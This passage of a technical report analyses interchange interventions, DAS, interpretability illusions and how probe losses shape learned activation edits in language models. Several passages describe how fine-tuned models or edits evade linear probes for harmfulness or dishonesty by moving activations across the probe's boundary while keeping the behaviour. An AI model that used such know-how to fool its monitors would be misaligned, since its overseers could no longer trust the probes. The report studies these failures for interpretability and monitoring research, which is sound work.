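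The excess remained about as large when Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the benchmark's agreement pairs so that only the noun's number changed. The original pairs also change the noun itself, as in "senators" and "minister", which could have pulled the output back under whole-state patching. The excess also remained on new sentences of the same type, although it often disappeared when the test sentences used a different construction or template.

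### Larger effects inside the network

At most sites inside the network, whole-state patching produces only part of the total effect, so $G$ must be measured at each site. Tanyel and Ayvaz did this at 18,221 combinations of task, layer and sentence region in the six smallest models. DAS with cross-entropy produced an effect significantly above $G$ at 16,489 of them. At about 4,300 sites, it changed the output even though whole-state patching had no significant positive effect. Most of these changes were small, with a median of $0.04T$.

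One of the larger gaps comes from a movie review that includes the words "I cherished it". At the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B, copying the whole activation from a negative review (or the reverse) moved the answer by about $0.1T$, whereas the DAS direction moved it by $0.86T$. Most of that difference depends on attention, in which each position draws on earlier ones with weights computed from their activations. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention weights at their base-run values, the DAS effect fell to $0.09T$. The DAS direction had made the final position attend more to the verb, which copying the whole activation did not do.

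Across all sites, holding attention fixed removed 58% of the summed excess over $G$, while whole-state patching kept 90% of its own effect. The first-order theory doesn't fully capture this route through attention. At 4,894 sites, at least one trained direction exceeded the predicted maximum, so the theory explains how an excess can arise inside the network but does not bound its size.

At these sites, a squared-error loss with $T$ as its target still pushes the learned effect above $G$, by a median of 0.09 times $T$, because a site may produce only a small share of $T$. When the target was the site's own $G$ instead, the learned effects stayed close to $G$.

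A direction can have a larger effect than whole-state patching without being trained. Outside one task family, the difference between class averages had 0.88 times the summed effect of whole-state patching, and the average gradient of $z$ had 0.93 times. The untrained direction halfway between them had 2.11 times. A loss that rewards larger effects leads to an excess because it selects such mixtures.

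An effect larger than $G$ therefore isn't stronger evidence that the site holds the concept. It also doesn't prove that the direction is wrong, since a direction whose effect exceeds $G$ can still lie close to the one the network uses.

### Dormant pathways

If the gradient in the two-dimensional example is instead $g = (0, 1)$ and $\Delta$ is still $(1, 0)$, the output does not depend on the only coordinate that changes, so whole-state patching has no effect. Patching along the direction halfway between $g$ and $\Delta$ still has an effect of $\tfrac12$.

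Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) had already described this kind of direction in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* and called it an interpretability illusion. The direction is the sum of a disconnected part, which differs between the inputs but has no effect on anything later in the network, and a dormant part, which can affect the output but hardly varies between the inputs. An interchange along this direction reads the difference from the disconnected part and writes some of it into the dormant part.

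Their toy network turns a number $x$ into the activation $h = (x, 0, x)$ and outputs $y = 2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The third entry carries the signal, the first is disconnected from the output, and the second is dormant because it is always 0. With $x = 1$ as the base and $x = 5$ as the source, the activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Replacing the base's third entry with the source's gives $(1, 0, 5)$ and an output of 5, which matches the source. An interchange along $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ gives $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output is also $2 \cdot 2 + 1 = 5$. This second edit matches the source's output for every pair of inputs, even though it doesn't change the entry that normally carries the signal.

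It also matches whole-state patching exactly, so comparing its effect with $G$ would not reveal anything wrong. Tanyel and Ayvaz point out that the illusion is defined by how the effect arises, whereas an excess is defined by the size of the effect.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 Small, using sentences such as "Then, Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the right answer is "Mary". Earlier work had found that certain attention heads pass on the position of the repeated name, and that the multilayer perceptron (MLP) in layer 8 contributes little. An MLP is the part of a transformer layer that expands the activation, applies a nonlinear function and projects the result back down. In this model it projects 3,072 numbers down to 768, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the expanded activation have no effect on later computation.

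They trained one DAS direction on the expanded MLP activation and another on the residual stream after layer 8. They intended each interchange to swap the position information and make the model answer "John". The table shows how much the correct name's lead in log-odds fell. A fall of 100% means the average lead was zero.

| What they patched | Fall in the lead | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
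| DAS direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| DAS direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same, without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the part of the direction that cannot affect the output by itself eliminated most of the effect in the MLP, but a similar removal in the residual stream left most of it intact. Every direction in the residual stream can affect some later layer, so a direction there counted as disconnected if three attention heads known to select the name did not read it. The residual direction also had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which those heads' attention responds most strongly.

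The test sentences used new names and templates, so overfitting is an unlikely explanation. Makelov and colleagues also replaced the MLP's weights with random ones and found a direction with an even stronger effect. This suggests that such directions come from the layer's geometry rather than from anything it has learned. The researchers expect to find such directions in most MLPs that lie between two components that communicate through the residual stream.

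### The case against calling it an illusion

Several developers of DAS disagreed. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) regard these directions as discoveries about distributed representations. They argue that activations generally vary across inputs in directions that don't affect later layers, so even a faithful direction can have a disconnected part. If so, finding a smaller effect after removing that part is not a sign of an illusion.

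They try to show this with the toy network. Makelov and colleagues consider the direction $(0, 0, 1)$ faithful. The part of it that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and using this shortened vector for the interchange gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5. By this calculation, the direction fails the test.

But the result depends on the vector's length. An interchange along a direction requires a vector of length 1, and the readable part gives an output of 5 once rescaled. The illusory direction's readable part lies on the same line, so that direction also passes the test. So the test can't distinguish the two directions in this small network, which supports the objection in a different way from the published calculation. In GPT-2, the MLP's output has 768 dimensions instead of one, so the readable parts of two directions need not coincide, and the test can distinguish them.

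Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that the toy network's labels are arbitrary, because rotating its axes makes the illusory direction take the role of the faithful one. But they argue that the corresponding rotation in a real model would have to mix the activations of separate components, such as an MLP and the residual stream, which have recognisably different functions.

Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. An edit that flips 4.2% of answers, in a model that gets more than 90% right, seems to them to have failed to find any relevant structure. They add that a fall in the right name's lead can mean very little. For example, if its probability drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the lead halves but the answer stays the same. That is true, but the average lead in this experiment corresponded to odds of about 33 to 1, and reducing it by 46.7% leaves odds of roughly 6 to 1.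 Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several components usually contribute to one answer, so a component matters if editing it removes half the lead, even if that edit alone rarely flips the answer.

The reply is more convincing about a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues changed GPT-2 XL's answer to a factual question, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in. They trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction only has to produce the source's answer and would probably not work for any other fact.

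Both groups agree on where the model keeps the position information. Wu and colleagues reached an interchange intervention accuracy of about 70% in the residual stream after layer 8 and 4% in the MLP. The two groups disagree about what a larger effect in the MLP would mean. Makelov and colleagues think it unlikely that an MLP contains two strong signals that normally cancel out almost exactly, whereas Wu and colleagues would treat a well-supported case of such cancellation as evidence of hidden causal structure. The cancelling signals don't help explain what the network does on ordinary inputs, because they add nothing to the prediction there. The random-weight experiment also gives a reason to doubt that training produced them.

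### Activations that no input produces

The illusory edit gives the toy network the activation $(3, 2, 1)$, although the second entry is 0 for every input. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) study this problem in general in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*. They call an edited activation divergent if it lies outside the range of activations that the network naturally produces for the intended class.

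An edit that combines natural activations can easily produce one outside that range. Suppose the activations for one class fill a disc of radius $r$. If an edit takes the first coordinate from the rightmost point and the second from the topmost, the result lies $r\sqrt2$ from the centre, outside the disc. Grant and colleagues also measured the distance between natural and edited activations for three common methods: adding a difference between class averages, reconstructing the activation with a sparse autoencoder, and Boundless DAS. The edited activations diverged from natural ones under all three methods, but Grant and colleagues don't take this to mean that earlier conclusions based on these methods are wrong.

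Divergence is harmless for many purposes if the later computation ignores it. For a later computation $f$ and a set $X$ of activations, they define the behavioural null-space as

$$\mathcal N(f, X) = \{v : f(h + v) = f(h)\ \text{for all } h \in X\}.$$

For example, the output might depend only on the sign of one coordinate, whose size usually rises and falls with a second coordinate. An interchange can then pair a small positive value of the first with a large value of the second. No input produces this combination, but the output doesn't change. The edit could still mislead someone who wants to explain the individual steps inside $f$.

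The harmful kind, which Grant and colleagues call "pernicious", activates a hidden pathway: a unit or direction that is inactive on natural inputs but affects the output after the edit. Their worked example has three hidden units,

$$\begin{aligned} u_1 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(0.75h_1 + 0.25h_2 + 0.5h_4 - 0.5),\\ u_2 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_2 - 0.5),\\ u_3 &= \mathrm{ReLU}(h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4), \end{aligned}$$

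and the network answers A if their sum is positive. Class A has the activations $(1, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 1, 1, 0)$, which activate $u_1$ and $u_2$ respectively. Class B has $(0, 0, 1, 0)$ and $(0, 0, 1, 1)$, which activate no unit. No natural input activates $u_3$.

The difference between the class averages is $(0.5, 0.5, 0, -0.5)$. Adding it to the first B activation gives $(0.5, 0.5, 1, -0.5)$, and the answer changes to A only because $u_3$ is now 0.5. Someone who looked only at the output would conclude that the edit had added the features that make an input an A. On the second B activation, the same edit works through $u_1$, which the network does use for class A. Whether a direction works through a unit that the network normally uses for a class can therefore depend on the input.

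Grant and colleagues suggest moving the edited activation to the nearest average of natural A activations. In this example, that removes the hidden pathway but also changes the answer back to B, because the midpoint between the two A activations, $(0.5, 0.5, 1, 0)$, activates no unit. An average of natural activations from one class may therefore not belong to that class.

An edit can also have side effects that appear only in some contexts. In an extended version of the network, a separate context signal can push the answer towards a third class, C. The edit lowers the signal needed for this from at least 1 to just above 0.75. An experimenter who tested the edit only with weaker signals would miss this side effect, and testing every context isn't feasible in a language model.

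Whether divergence matters depends on the researcher's claim, because a hidden pathway undermines an explanation of the network but not necessarily an attempt to control it. As a partial remedy, Grant and colleagues add a loss that keeps edited activations close to natural ones, though they warn that smaller divergence doesn't rule out hidden pathways. The length of the edit is also a poor warning sign, because an interchange along one direction never moves the activation further than whole-state patching.

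### When the map is too flexible

All the learned interchanges so far use a rotation, which can only choose new axes for the activation. An experimenter could instead use an invertible nonlinear map to convert the activation into an algorithm's variables, swap them, and convert the result back. The definition of causal abstraction, the framework behind DAS, allows this. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) prove that with no limit on the map, and under assumptions they consider reasonable, any neural network can be aligned with any algorithm. A perfect interchange score would then give no evidence about which algorithm the network uses.

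A rough intuition is that if every input produces a different activation, a flexible enough map can identify the input from its activation. The map can then compute the algorithm's variables itself and, after the swap, select an activation that leads to the required output. The researcher would then be crediting the network with computation done by the map.

Powerful probes have a similar problem, as Hewitt and Liang found when their larger probe memorised random word labels. A nonlinear interchange map has even more freedom, because it changes the activation as well as reading it. Restricting the map to a rotation avoids the problem, but assumes that the network stores its variables linearly, so it may miss variables stored in other ways. Sutter and colleagues see no principled way to weigh an unrestricted map's accuracy against its complexity. The gains from nonlinear maps in the BlackboxNLP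 competition are therefore hard to interpret.

A linear map does not solve everything, since the excess effects that Tanyel and Ayvaz measured needed only one direction.

### Which faults a probe could help to correct

A probe loss can correct a fault only if the fault shows in the activation. Dormant pathways and harmful divergence are faults in what the edited activation contains, so a probe loss might correct them. In the toy network, the faithful and illusory edits give the same output for every pair, so their output loss is the same. Only a term computed from the activation could favour $(1, 0, 5)$ over $(3, 2, 1)$. Whether a particular probe would do so depends on which entries it uses.

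Excess effects are a problem with the target of the output loss. The activation may contain signs of them, such as the 0.354 along the second coordinate in the two-dimensional example, and a probe loss might happen to reduce them. But a probe loss doesn't depend on $G$, so it can't be used to determine when the output has moved far enough. In the experiments of Tanyel and Ayvaz, learned effects inside the network came close to $G$ only when the output loss was aimed at $G$.

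Output-only training can also mislead when the map is too flexible, because such a map can meet the output requirements of almost any algorithm. Adding a probe loss is unlikely to help, since the map could probably satisfy a fixed probe as well. The map itself has to be restricted.

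## What a probe loss does to a learned intervention

A probe loss depends only on the activation that the probe reads, so it can change a learned edit only along features that affect the probe's prediction. Later layers may not use those features. The derivations and worked examples below are this report's own unless a source is cited.

### Where the gradient points

Take a frozen linear probe with weights $w$ that gives the target value a probability of $p$ on the edited activation. For an additive edit $\tilde h = h + v$, where the learned vector $v$ includes the strength, the gradient with respect to $v$ is the one that gradient edits follow:

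$$\nabla_v L_{\text{probe}} = -(1-p)\,w.$$

The gradient averaged over any set of sentences is still a multiple of $w$, so plain gradient descent on the probe loss can only move $v$ along $w$. In an 896-dimensional activation, only the output loss acts directly on the 895 dimensions perpendicular to $w$. A nonlinear probe's gradient doesn't contain information about the later layers either.

This loss has no minimum, so it keeps pushing $v$ further along $w$, though more and more weakly. A hinge loss stops pushing because it is zero once the score is past the boundary by a set margin. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) uses a hinge loss with a margin of 1 to fine-tune language models against probes for harmfulness and dishonesty.

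An interchange along a unit direction $d$ behaves differently. With $\Delta = h_s - h_b$ as before, the edit adds $(d^\top\Delta)\,d$ to the base activation, so the probe's score changes by exactly

$$(w^\top d)(d^\top\Delta).$$

Whole-state patching changes the probe's score by $w^\top\Delta$. Tanyel and Ayvaz derived the same formulas for the output to first order, with the output's gradient in place of $w$, so their result about excess effects carries over. The score rises most when $d$ lies halfway between $w$ and $\Delta$. That rise is $\tfrac12(1 + 1/\cos\theta)$ times the natural change, where $\theta$ is now the angle between $w$ and $\Delta$. Cross-entropy falls whenever the score rises, so a cross-entropy probe loss pulls $d$ towards that overshoot. Using a squared error to match the score to the probe's reading on the source activation removes this pull.

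The gradient for an interchange, before the step that keeps $d$ at unit length, is

$$\nabla_d L_{\text{probe}} = -(1-p)\big[(d^\top\Delta)\,w + (w^\top d)\,\Delta\big].$$

The second term pulls $d$ towards the difference between the two activations, which gives some protection against a badly chosen $w$. This term is missing for an additive edit.

### An example with three coordinates

To put numbers on the earlier example of a noisy coordinate $u$ that later layers use and a clean coordinate $n$ that they ignore, let $c$ be the subject's number, $+1$ for plural and $-1$ for singular, with both equally common. Let $u$ be $c$ plus normal noise with standard deviation 1, and let $n$ be $c$ plus noise with standard deviation 0.1. The sign of $u$ predicts the number 84% of the time, while the sign of $n$ is practically always right. Given both coordinates, the log-odds of plural are

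$$\frac{2u}{1^2} + \frac{2n}{0.1^2} = 2u + 200n,$$

so the best probe has weights proportional to $(1, 100)$. With $w = (1, 100)$, the average score is 101 for plural subjects and $-101$ for singular ones. The smallest edit that takes the score from one average to the other is

$$v = \frac{202}{\lVert w\rVert^2}\,w = \frac{202}{10001}\,(1, 100) \approx (0.02,\ 2.02).$$

The coordinate that the network uses moves by 0.02, which is 1% of its natural change of 2.

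On Mess3, Emneby and colleagues computed their edits by the same rule, extended to several targets. In their unpenalised probe, 91.5% of the squared weight was on a single direction with a variance of about $10^{-18}$.

The next example adds a third coordinate $m$, which averages zero and varies between sentences for reasons unrelated to number. Later layers respond to it as strongly as to $u$, so the log-odds of "are" over "is" are $z = 2u + 2m$. The best probe gives $m$ a weight of zero. The table compares several edits that start from the average singular activation. Training for the additive edits starts with no edit and uses squared errors whose targets are the natural changes, 202 in the probe's score and 4 in the output.

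| Edit | Change in $u$ | Change in $n$ | Change in $m$ | Change in probe score | Change in $z$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural change | 2 | 2 | 0 | 202 | 4 |
| Additive, probe loss only | 0.02 | 2.02 | 0 | 202 | 0.04 |
| Additive, output loss only | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Additive, both losses | 1.01 | 2.01 | 0.99 | 202 | 4 |
| Interchange, largest probe score | 1.01 | 2.41 | 0 | 242 | 2.03 |

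With the output loss alone, $u$ and $m$ each produce half of the effect on the verb. Adding the probe loss reduces the change in $m$ from 1 to 0.99 and moves $n$ by 2.01. Both losses are then zero, so the intervention appears to succeed on both the probe and the verb, although half of its effect on the verb comes from a coordinate that does not change with the subject's number.

This happens because the two losses fix only two numbers, but the activation has three coordinates. An interchange has less freedom because it can only write what it copies from the source. When trained on both targets, it can make the natural change exactly, but another direction also meets both targets and produces the edit in the fourth row.

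The last row shows the protection that the term in $\Delta$ gives. Even with no output loss, the interchange moves $u$ by half its natural change, about 50 times as far as the additive edit does. It also overshoots the probe's natural score by 20%.

Replacing squared errors with cross-entropy makes the imbalance worse at the start of training. At the average singular activation, the probe loss is about 202 and the output loss is about 2.1. With $\lambda = 1$, the first steps go almost entirely into $n$, and the probe loss has moved $u$ by only about 0.01 by the time it is nearly zero.

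The probe's high accuracy causes the trouble here, and a less accurate probe would do better. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes detecting a concept from finding the direction along which activations change with it. If nothing else differs between the classes, the difference between class averages estimates that direction. In the example, the averages differ by $(2, 2, 0)$. For a probe with weights $(1, 1, 0)$, the smallest edit that takes the score from one average to the other is also $(2, 2, 0)$, so it matches the natural change. This edit raises $z$ by 4, which leaves no error for the output loss to correct, and $m$ does not change.

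That result is fragile. The weight on $m$ is still zero, and training with a cross-entropy output loss would use $m$ to make "are" even more probable. Differences between averages also pick up any other concept that tends to occur with number, and some of these differences push the output the wrong way, as the inverted vectors found by Torop and colleagues show.

### Four ways to connect the probe

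So far the probe has been frozen and its gradient has reached the edit. If a stop-gradient operation blocks that gradient, the probe only monitors. The same operation does not fully remove the probe's influence when a language model is trained on a probe's score for its own generated text. Fel and colleagues write out the gradient for this case in two parts. One part changes which texts the model generates, and the other changes the score that a given text receives. Stopping the gradient through the score removes only the second part, so the probe still shapes the model through the first. An edit on a fixed pair of sentences involves no sampling, so the first part is absent and the stop-gradient removes the probe's entire training signal.

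A probe can influence which intervention a researcher ends up with even when no gradient passes through it. A researcher who trains twenty edits from different starting points and keeps the one with the best probe reading has selected for that reading.

The simplest way to train on a probe loss is to backpropagate through a frozen probe. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* found frozen probes easy to exploit, because the fine-tuned model moved its activations across the probe's boundary and kept the unwanted behaviour. It addressed this by repeatedly updating the probes on the same labelled texts, run through the current model. This doesn't help with a learned intervention, because the network's weights are fixed, so the labelled texts always produce the same activations and refitting returns the same probe. The probe's accuracy on natural activations doesn't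 change either. Only the edited activations can drift from those the probe was trained on, so refitting can help only if it includes them.

When the probe is trained on edited activations, the value that each edit was meant to write is a poor choice of label. The probe and the edit then lower the same loss together, and any difference the probe can detect between the two kinds of edited activation is enough to lower it. Suppose a fourth coordinate is always zero in natural activations and no later layer uses it. An edit could write $+5$ there for plural and $-5$ for singular, and the probe would learn to read it. The probe loss would be close to zero, even though the edit would have nothing to do with how the network represents number. An interchange can't create a code like this, because it copies only differences that exist between real activations, but it can still select $n$.

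One could instead label an edited activation as plural only if the network then predicts "are". The probe would learn to tell effective edits from ineffective ones, so it would approximate the later layers and add little to the output loss. Another option is to train the probe to distinguish edited activations from natural plural ones while training the edit to make that difficult. Writing $+5$ into an empty coordinate would then fail immediately. But the probe would measure how natural the activation looks, as the loss proposed by Grant and colleagues does, and would no longer detect grammatical number itself.

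The remaining arrangement uses one vector for both jobs: the probe's weights point along the same unit direction $d$ that the interchange copies. After the edit, the coordinate that the probe reads is

$$d^\top\tilde h = d^\top h_b + (d^\top h_s - d^\top h_b)\,d^\top d = d^\top h_s.$$

The probe's reading on the edited activation equals its reading on the source for any $d$, so the probe can't check the edit. Its loss measures only how well $d$ separates plural from singular in natural source activations, and training becomes a compromise between a direction that predicts number and one that changes the verb. Setting $\lambda = 0$ gives DAS, and a very large $\lambda$ gives the probe's own direction. Arora and colleagues included both methods in their comparison.

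In the three-coordinate example, copying $u$ alone and copying along the direction halfway between $u$ and $n$ both raise $z$ by 4. The halfway direction has a lower probe loss because it predicts number with 98% accuracy, compared with 84% for $u$. As $\lambda$ increases, the learned direction turns further towards $n$, and its effect on the verb falls almost to zero. Sharing the vector penalises the use of $m$ somewhat, because $m$ adds noise to the reading. It would not penalise a coordinate that is constant on natural inputs, because such a coordinate adds no noise.

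### Probing at a later layer

The probe doesn't have to sit at the intervention site. If it reads an activation $h'$ further on and has weights $w'$ there, its gradient reaches the edit through the layers in between:

$$\nabla_{\tilde h} L_{\text{probe}} = -(1-p)\,J^\top w'.$$

The matrix $J$ lists how much each entry of $h'$ changes when each entry of $\tilde h$ changes. An edit to a coordinate that has no influence on $h'$ gets no credit, which seems to solve the problem of unused correlates such as $n$.

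At the same position in the text, the residual stream mostly carries $n$ forward whether or not any layer uses it. This is because each layer adds to the stream, which makes $J$ a product of terms, each the identity matrix plus one layer's contribution. Fel and colleagues use this fact to show that a training signal at one layer passes down to every earlier block. Because $n$ is still in the stream, a probe five layers later can detect it, give it more weight than $u$, and push the edit towards it.

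Moving the probe to another position makes a bigger difference. In "The author near the senators", suppose the edit is at "author" and the probe is at "senators". No identity term connects the two positions, so the edit can affect the probe only through what attention copies between them. If attention copies $u$ but not $n$, the gradient on $n$ is zero. Even this filter is imperfect, because attention might copy number for some purpose other than choosing the verb.

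A probe at a later position encourages the use of $m$, whereas a probe at the site only fails to restrain it. Suppose the activation at "senators" holds the sum $u + m$, which the network then uses to choose the verb. A probe there reads the sum, so its gradient at the site points along $(1, 0, 1)$, as the output loss's gradient does. The probe encourages the use of $m$ because a change in $m$ affects the sum in the same way as a change in the subject's number.

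This progression ends at the last layer. If a linear probe there happened to use the difference between the output vectors for "are" and "is", it would compute the output's own log-odds, apart from the final normalisation, and its loss would duplicate the output loss. The probe would be more causally relevant, but it would no longer provide any information that the output lacks.

Placing the probe later has another advantage when the probe is linear. Fel and colleagues removed the background of bird photographs from the class averages at layer 9 of a vision model while it was still training. At that layer, a newly fitted linear probe then detected the background at close to chance, while a nonlinear probe still detected it almost perfectly. The accuracy of linear probes recovered within two layers. A linear probe at the intervention site might likewise produce no useful gradient for a concept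 stored there nonlinearly, while a linear probe slightly later might produce a strong one.

### The case for letting the gradient through

Counterfactual pairs are hard to collect because the two inputs must differ in the right variable and in little else. Dalton had 1,024 training pairs for the carry in addition, but the subspaces DAS learned there spanned about half of the activation's dimensions, and a subspace of that size has about 4.2 million free parameters. A probe needs only labelled examples, which are far easier to collect, and it can rule out many directions. In Llama-2-7B, Emneby and colleagues measured how each of the 4,096 principal components covaried with birth year across thousands of names. For all but 120 components, the covariance was within three standard errors of zero. Chance alone would put about 11 outside that range, so the labels do identify a small set of components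 worth searching.

A probe loss can reduce the random error of a learned direction, but the bias it adds can cancel that gain. Even with a million labelled sentences, the best probe in the three-coordinate example gives $n$ a hundred times the weight of $u$. More counterfactual pairs reduce the random error of an output-trained direction, but at a fixed $\lambda$ they don't remove the bias from the probe. A probe loss therefore makes most sense when pairs are few, with a weight that falls as pairs accumulate. A shortage of pairs may not have been the problem in Dalton's case, because whole-state patching also failed there and it has no learned parameters.

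Another argument starts from the fact that many edits can have the same effect on the output. Fel and colleagues make the corresponding argument about training whole models: the task leaves a choice among equally good solutions, and a constraint on internal representations can make that choice. The toy network of Makelov and colleagues shows how this could work for an edit. Its activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and its output is twice the second entry plus the third. Here are three interchanges from $x = 1$ to $x = 5$, all of which give the correct output of 5, with the readings of a probe that averages the first and third entries:

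| Direction | Edited activation | Output | Probe reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(0, 0, 1)$ | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 | 3 |
| $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt2$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 | 2 |
| $(1, 0, 1)/\sqrt2$ | $(5, 0, 5)$ | 5 | 5 |

The output loss doesn't distinguish between these directions. A probe loss with a target of 5, the probe's reading on the source, is zero only for the last direction, which reproduces the source activation exactly and leaves the dormant second entry unchanged. Makelov and colleagues' faithful direction has a lower probe loss than their illusory one, but neither has the lowest.

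However, the quality of this choice depends on the probe. A probe that reads only the first entry is equally accurate on natural inputs, since that entry always equals $x$. The direction $(5, 2, 1)/\sqrt{30}$ then satisfies both losses for every pair. Intervening to change $x = 1$ to $x = 5$ gives $(5, 1.6, 1.8)$, with an output of 5 and a probe reading of 5, but most of the output comes from the dormant entry. The first version worked because its probe spread its weight over every entry that carries the concept, but accuracy on natural inputs gives no reason to prefer either probe.

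A probe's labels also give a name to the property the edit is meant to change. An output loss on "is" and "are" only requires "are" to score higher than "is", which a late edit could achieve by raising the score of "are" directly. A probe trained on many verbs and constructions ties the edit to the subject's number more generally. But the probe learns whatever separates the labelled classes, including the number of nearby nouns if that correlates with the subject's number. A more direct way to target number is to train the edit to produce other effects of a plural subject, such as continuing "The author near the senators admired" with "themselves". These loss terms use the network's own behaviour, as multi-task DAS does, but they need suitable sentences for each effect.

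### The case against

The most concrete objection is that a probe loss can train the intervention to change a correlate that later layers don't use, such as the coordinate $n$. In the three-coordinate example this is harmless as long as the output loss makes sure that the verb changes too, because the movement in $n$ affects nothing. With real correlates, it can do damage. If a probe for the subject's number has picked up the number of a nearby noun, its loss will train the intervention to change that noun's number as well, and later layers may use that number for a pronoun in the next clause. A loss on "is" and "are" wouldn't measure the damage. Penalised probes, differences between averages, and training the probe on sentences in which the two nouns' numbers are uncorrelated all reduce the problem, but none of them guarantees that the remaining weights match what the network uses.

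The second objection is that a probe stops being a useful measure once it becomes a training target. *Probe-based Fine-tuning for Reducing Toxicity* (2025) describes this as an instance of Goodhart's law. When Fel and colleagues trained models by passing gradients through a probe, activations grew so large that the training code excluded them from the loss, so a low loss no longer meant that the concept was gone. An additive edit tends to grow in the same way, because its probe gradient pushes along $w$ without limit.

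Two replies are partly convincing. A learned edit has much less room to evade a probe than a model with trainable weights. It can't move the network's natural encoding of number, and an interchange along a single direction can write only a multiple of that direction. Fel and colleagues also argue that evasion takes identifiable forms, each of which leaves traces that a suitable new probe can detect. The toxicity paper proposes more diverse probes and retraining. Diversity helps an intervention only if the probes use different features. Sixteen probes fitted to the same sentences could all rely on $n$, and an edit that satisfies one would then satisfy the rest.

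Finally, a probe that has helped train an edit is no longer an independent test of it. The probe's output on the edited activation shows that the optimisation worked and little else. *RAPTOR* (2026), a method for fitting logistic probes and steering with them, is an especially clear example. It keeps the direction of an additive edit fixed and adjusts the strength until the probe's probability on the edited activation reaches 0.9999 or 0.0001. One of its reported measures is how often the probe reaches that target. This measure is useful for checking the adjustment, but it can't show that the generated text changed.

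Holding out a probe for validation restores some of the independence, but if that probe also relies on $n$, it will score the same edits as successful, including the one that moves $u$ by 1% of its natural change. A probe trained on sentences where $n$ does not match the subject's number would detect that edit, but only if someone already suspects $n$ and can construct those sentences.

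## Experiments that combine the two kinds of training signal

The most direct way to measure what a probe loss adds would be to train the same intervention with $\lambda = 0$ and with $\lambda > 0$, using the same pairs and starting points. No published experiment appears to do this, although one may exist under a different name. Several experiments come close, but they either use a second training signal other than a classifier's error or change the network's weights instead of training an edit to its activations, so the evidence is indirect.

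### One direction for detecting and steering

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for steering language models, tests each method on detecting a concept in a text and on making a model write about it. Most of the methods use a single direction for both tasks. One of these is ReFT-r1, a new method that Wu and colleagues describe as combining the training objectives of a linear probe and supervised steering.

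ReFT-r1 learns a vector $w$ of unit length at one layer. For a text with activations $h_1, \dots, h_n$, it gives each token a detection score,

$$a_i = \mathrm{ReLU}(w^\top h_i).$$

It then averages the $k$ largest scores and adds $w$ to every token's activation with that strength:

$$\tilde h_i = h_i + \bar a\, w, \qquad \bar a = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in T} a_j,$$

where $T$ is the set of $k$ tokens with the largest scores. The loss has two terms:

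$$L(w) = -\sum_t \log p\big(y_t \mid y_{<t}, x;\; h \leftarrow \tilde h\big) + \lambda \sum_{i \notin T} a_i.$$

The first term is an output loss. It falls when the edit makes the example response $y$, which mentions the concept, more probable. The second term is a sparsity penalty, which lowers the scores of all tokens outside the top $k$. If four tokens score 5, 3, 1 and 0 and $k = 2$, the edit has strength 4 and the penalty is $\lambda$.

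Despite the description, neither term compares a score with a concept label, so this isn't a probe loss in the sense used here. The labels only determine which texts serve as examples of the concept. The gradient shows how $w$ can become a detector anyway. Let $G$ be the output loss's gradient with respect to the edited activations, summed over tokens, and let $\bar h_T$ be the average activation of the top $k$ tokens. As long as their scores are positive,

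$$\nabla_w L = \bar a\, G + (G^\top w)\,\bar h_T + \lambda \sum_{i \notin T,\; a_i > 0} h_i .$$

The first term would also appear for an ordinary steering vector. The second appears because the strength of the edit depends on the detection scores. When adding more of $w$ lowers the output loss, $G^\top w$ is negative, and in a gradient descent step the second term turns $w$ towards the activations of the highest-scoring tokens. The last term turns $w$ away from the activations of the other tokens. Training therefore favours a direction that scores much higher on a few tokens than on the rest, and most of this effect comes from the output loss.

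Wu and colleagues tested the methods on instruction-tuned versions of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, at two layers of each, with 500 concepts per layer. Each concept had 144 training texts, half of which GPT-4o-mini wrote to include the concept. To test steering, they had the model answer ten instructions per concept while the edit was active. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on presence of the concept, relevance to the instruction and fluency, and the final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. They used half of the instructions to choose the steering strength and the other half to measure the result.

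The table shows averages over the four layers. LoReFT is the subspace edit with learned target values described earlier. Wu and colleagues tested it only for steering.

| Method | Source of the gradient | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | concept labels | 0.940 | 0.098 |
| Difference of means | none | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Supervised steering vector | output | 0.912 | 0.026 |
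| ReFT-r1 | output and sparsity penalty | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| LoReFT | output | – | 0.741 |
| Prompting | none | 0.929 | 0.894 |

The probe, the difference of means and ReFT-r1 show no statistically significant difference in how well they detect concepts, but ReFT-r1 steers more than five times as well as the probe. Training a direction partly on the output can thus make it far more useful for steering while keeping nearly all of its value as a detector. This is good evidence for adding an output loss to a detector. It does not show what a detection loss adds to an intervention already trained on the output, which is the question here.

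The closest comparison for that question is the supervised steering vector, which is trained on the output loss alone. ReFT-r1 does far better, but the methods differ in more than the sparsity penalty. The supervised vector has no fixed length and doesn't adapt its strength to the text. Training adds the vector exactly as learned, whereas the steering test multiplies it by a chosen factor and by the largest detection score in the evaluation data. It may score so badly largely because the test never uses it at its learned strength.

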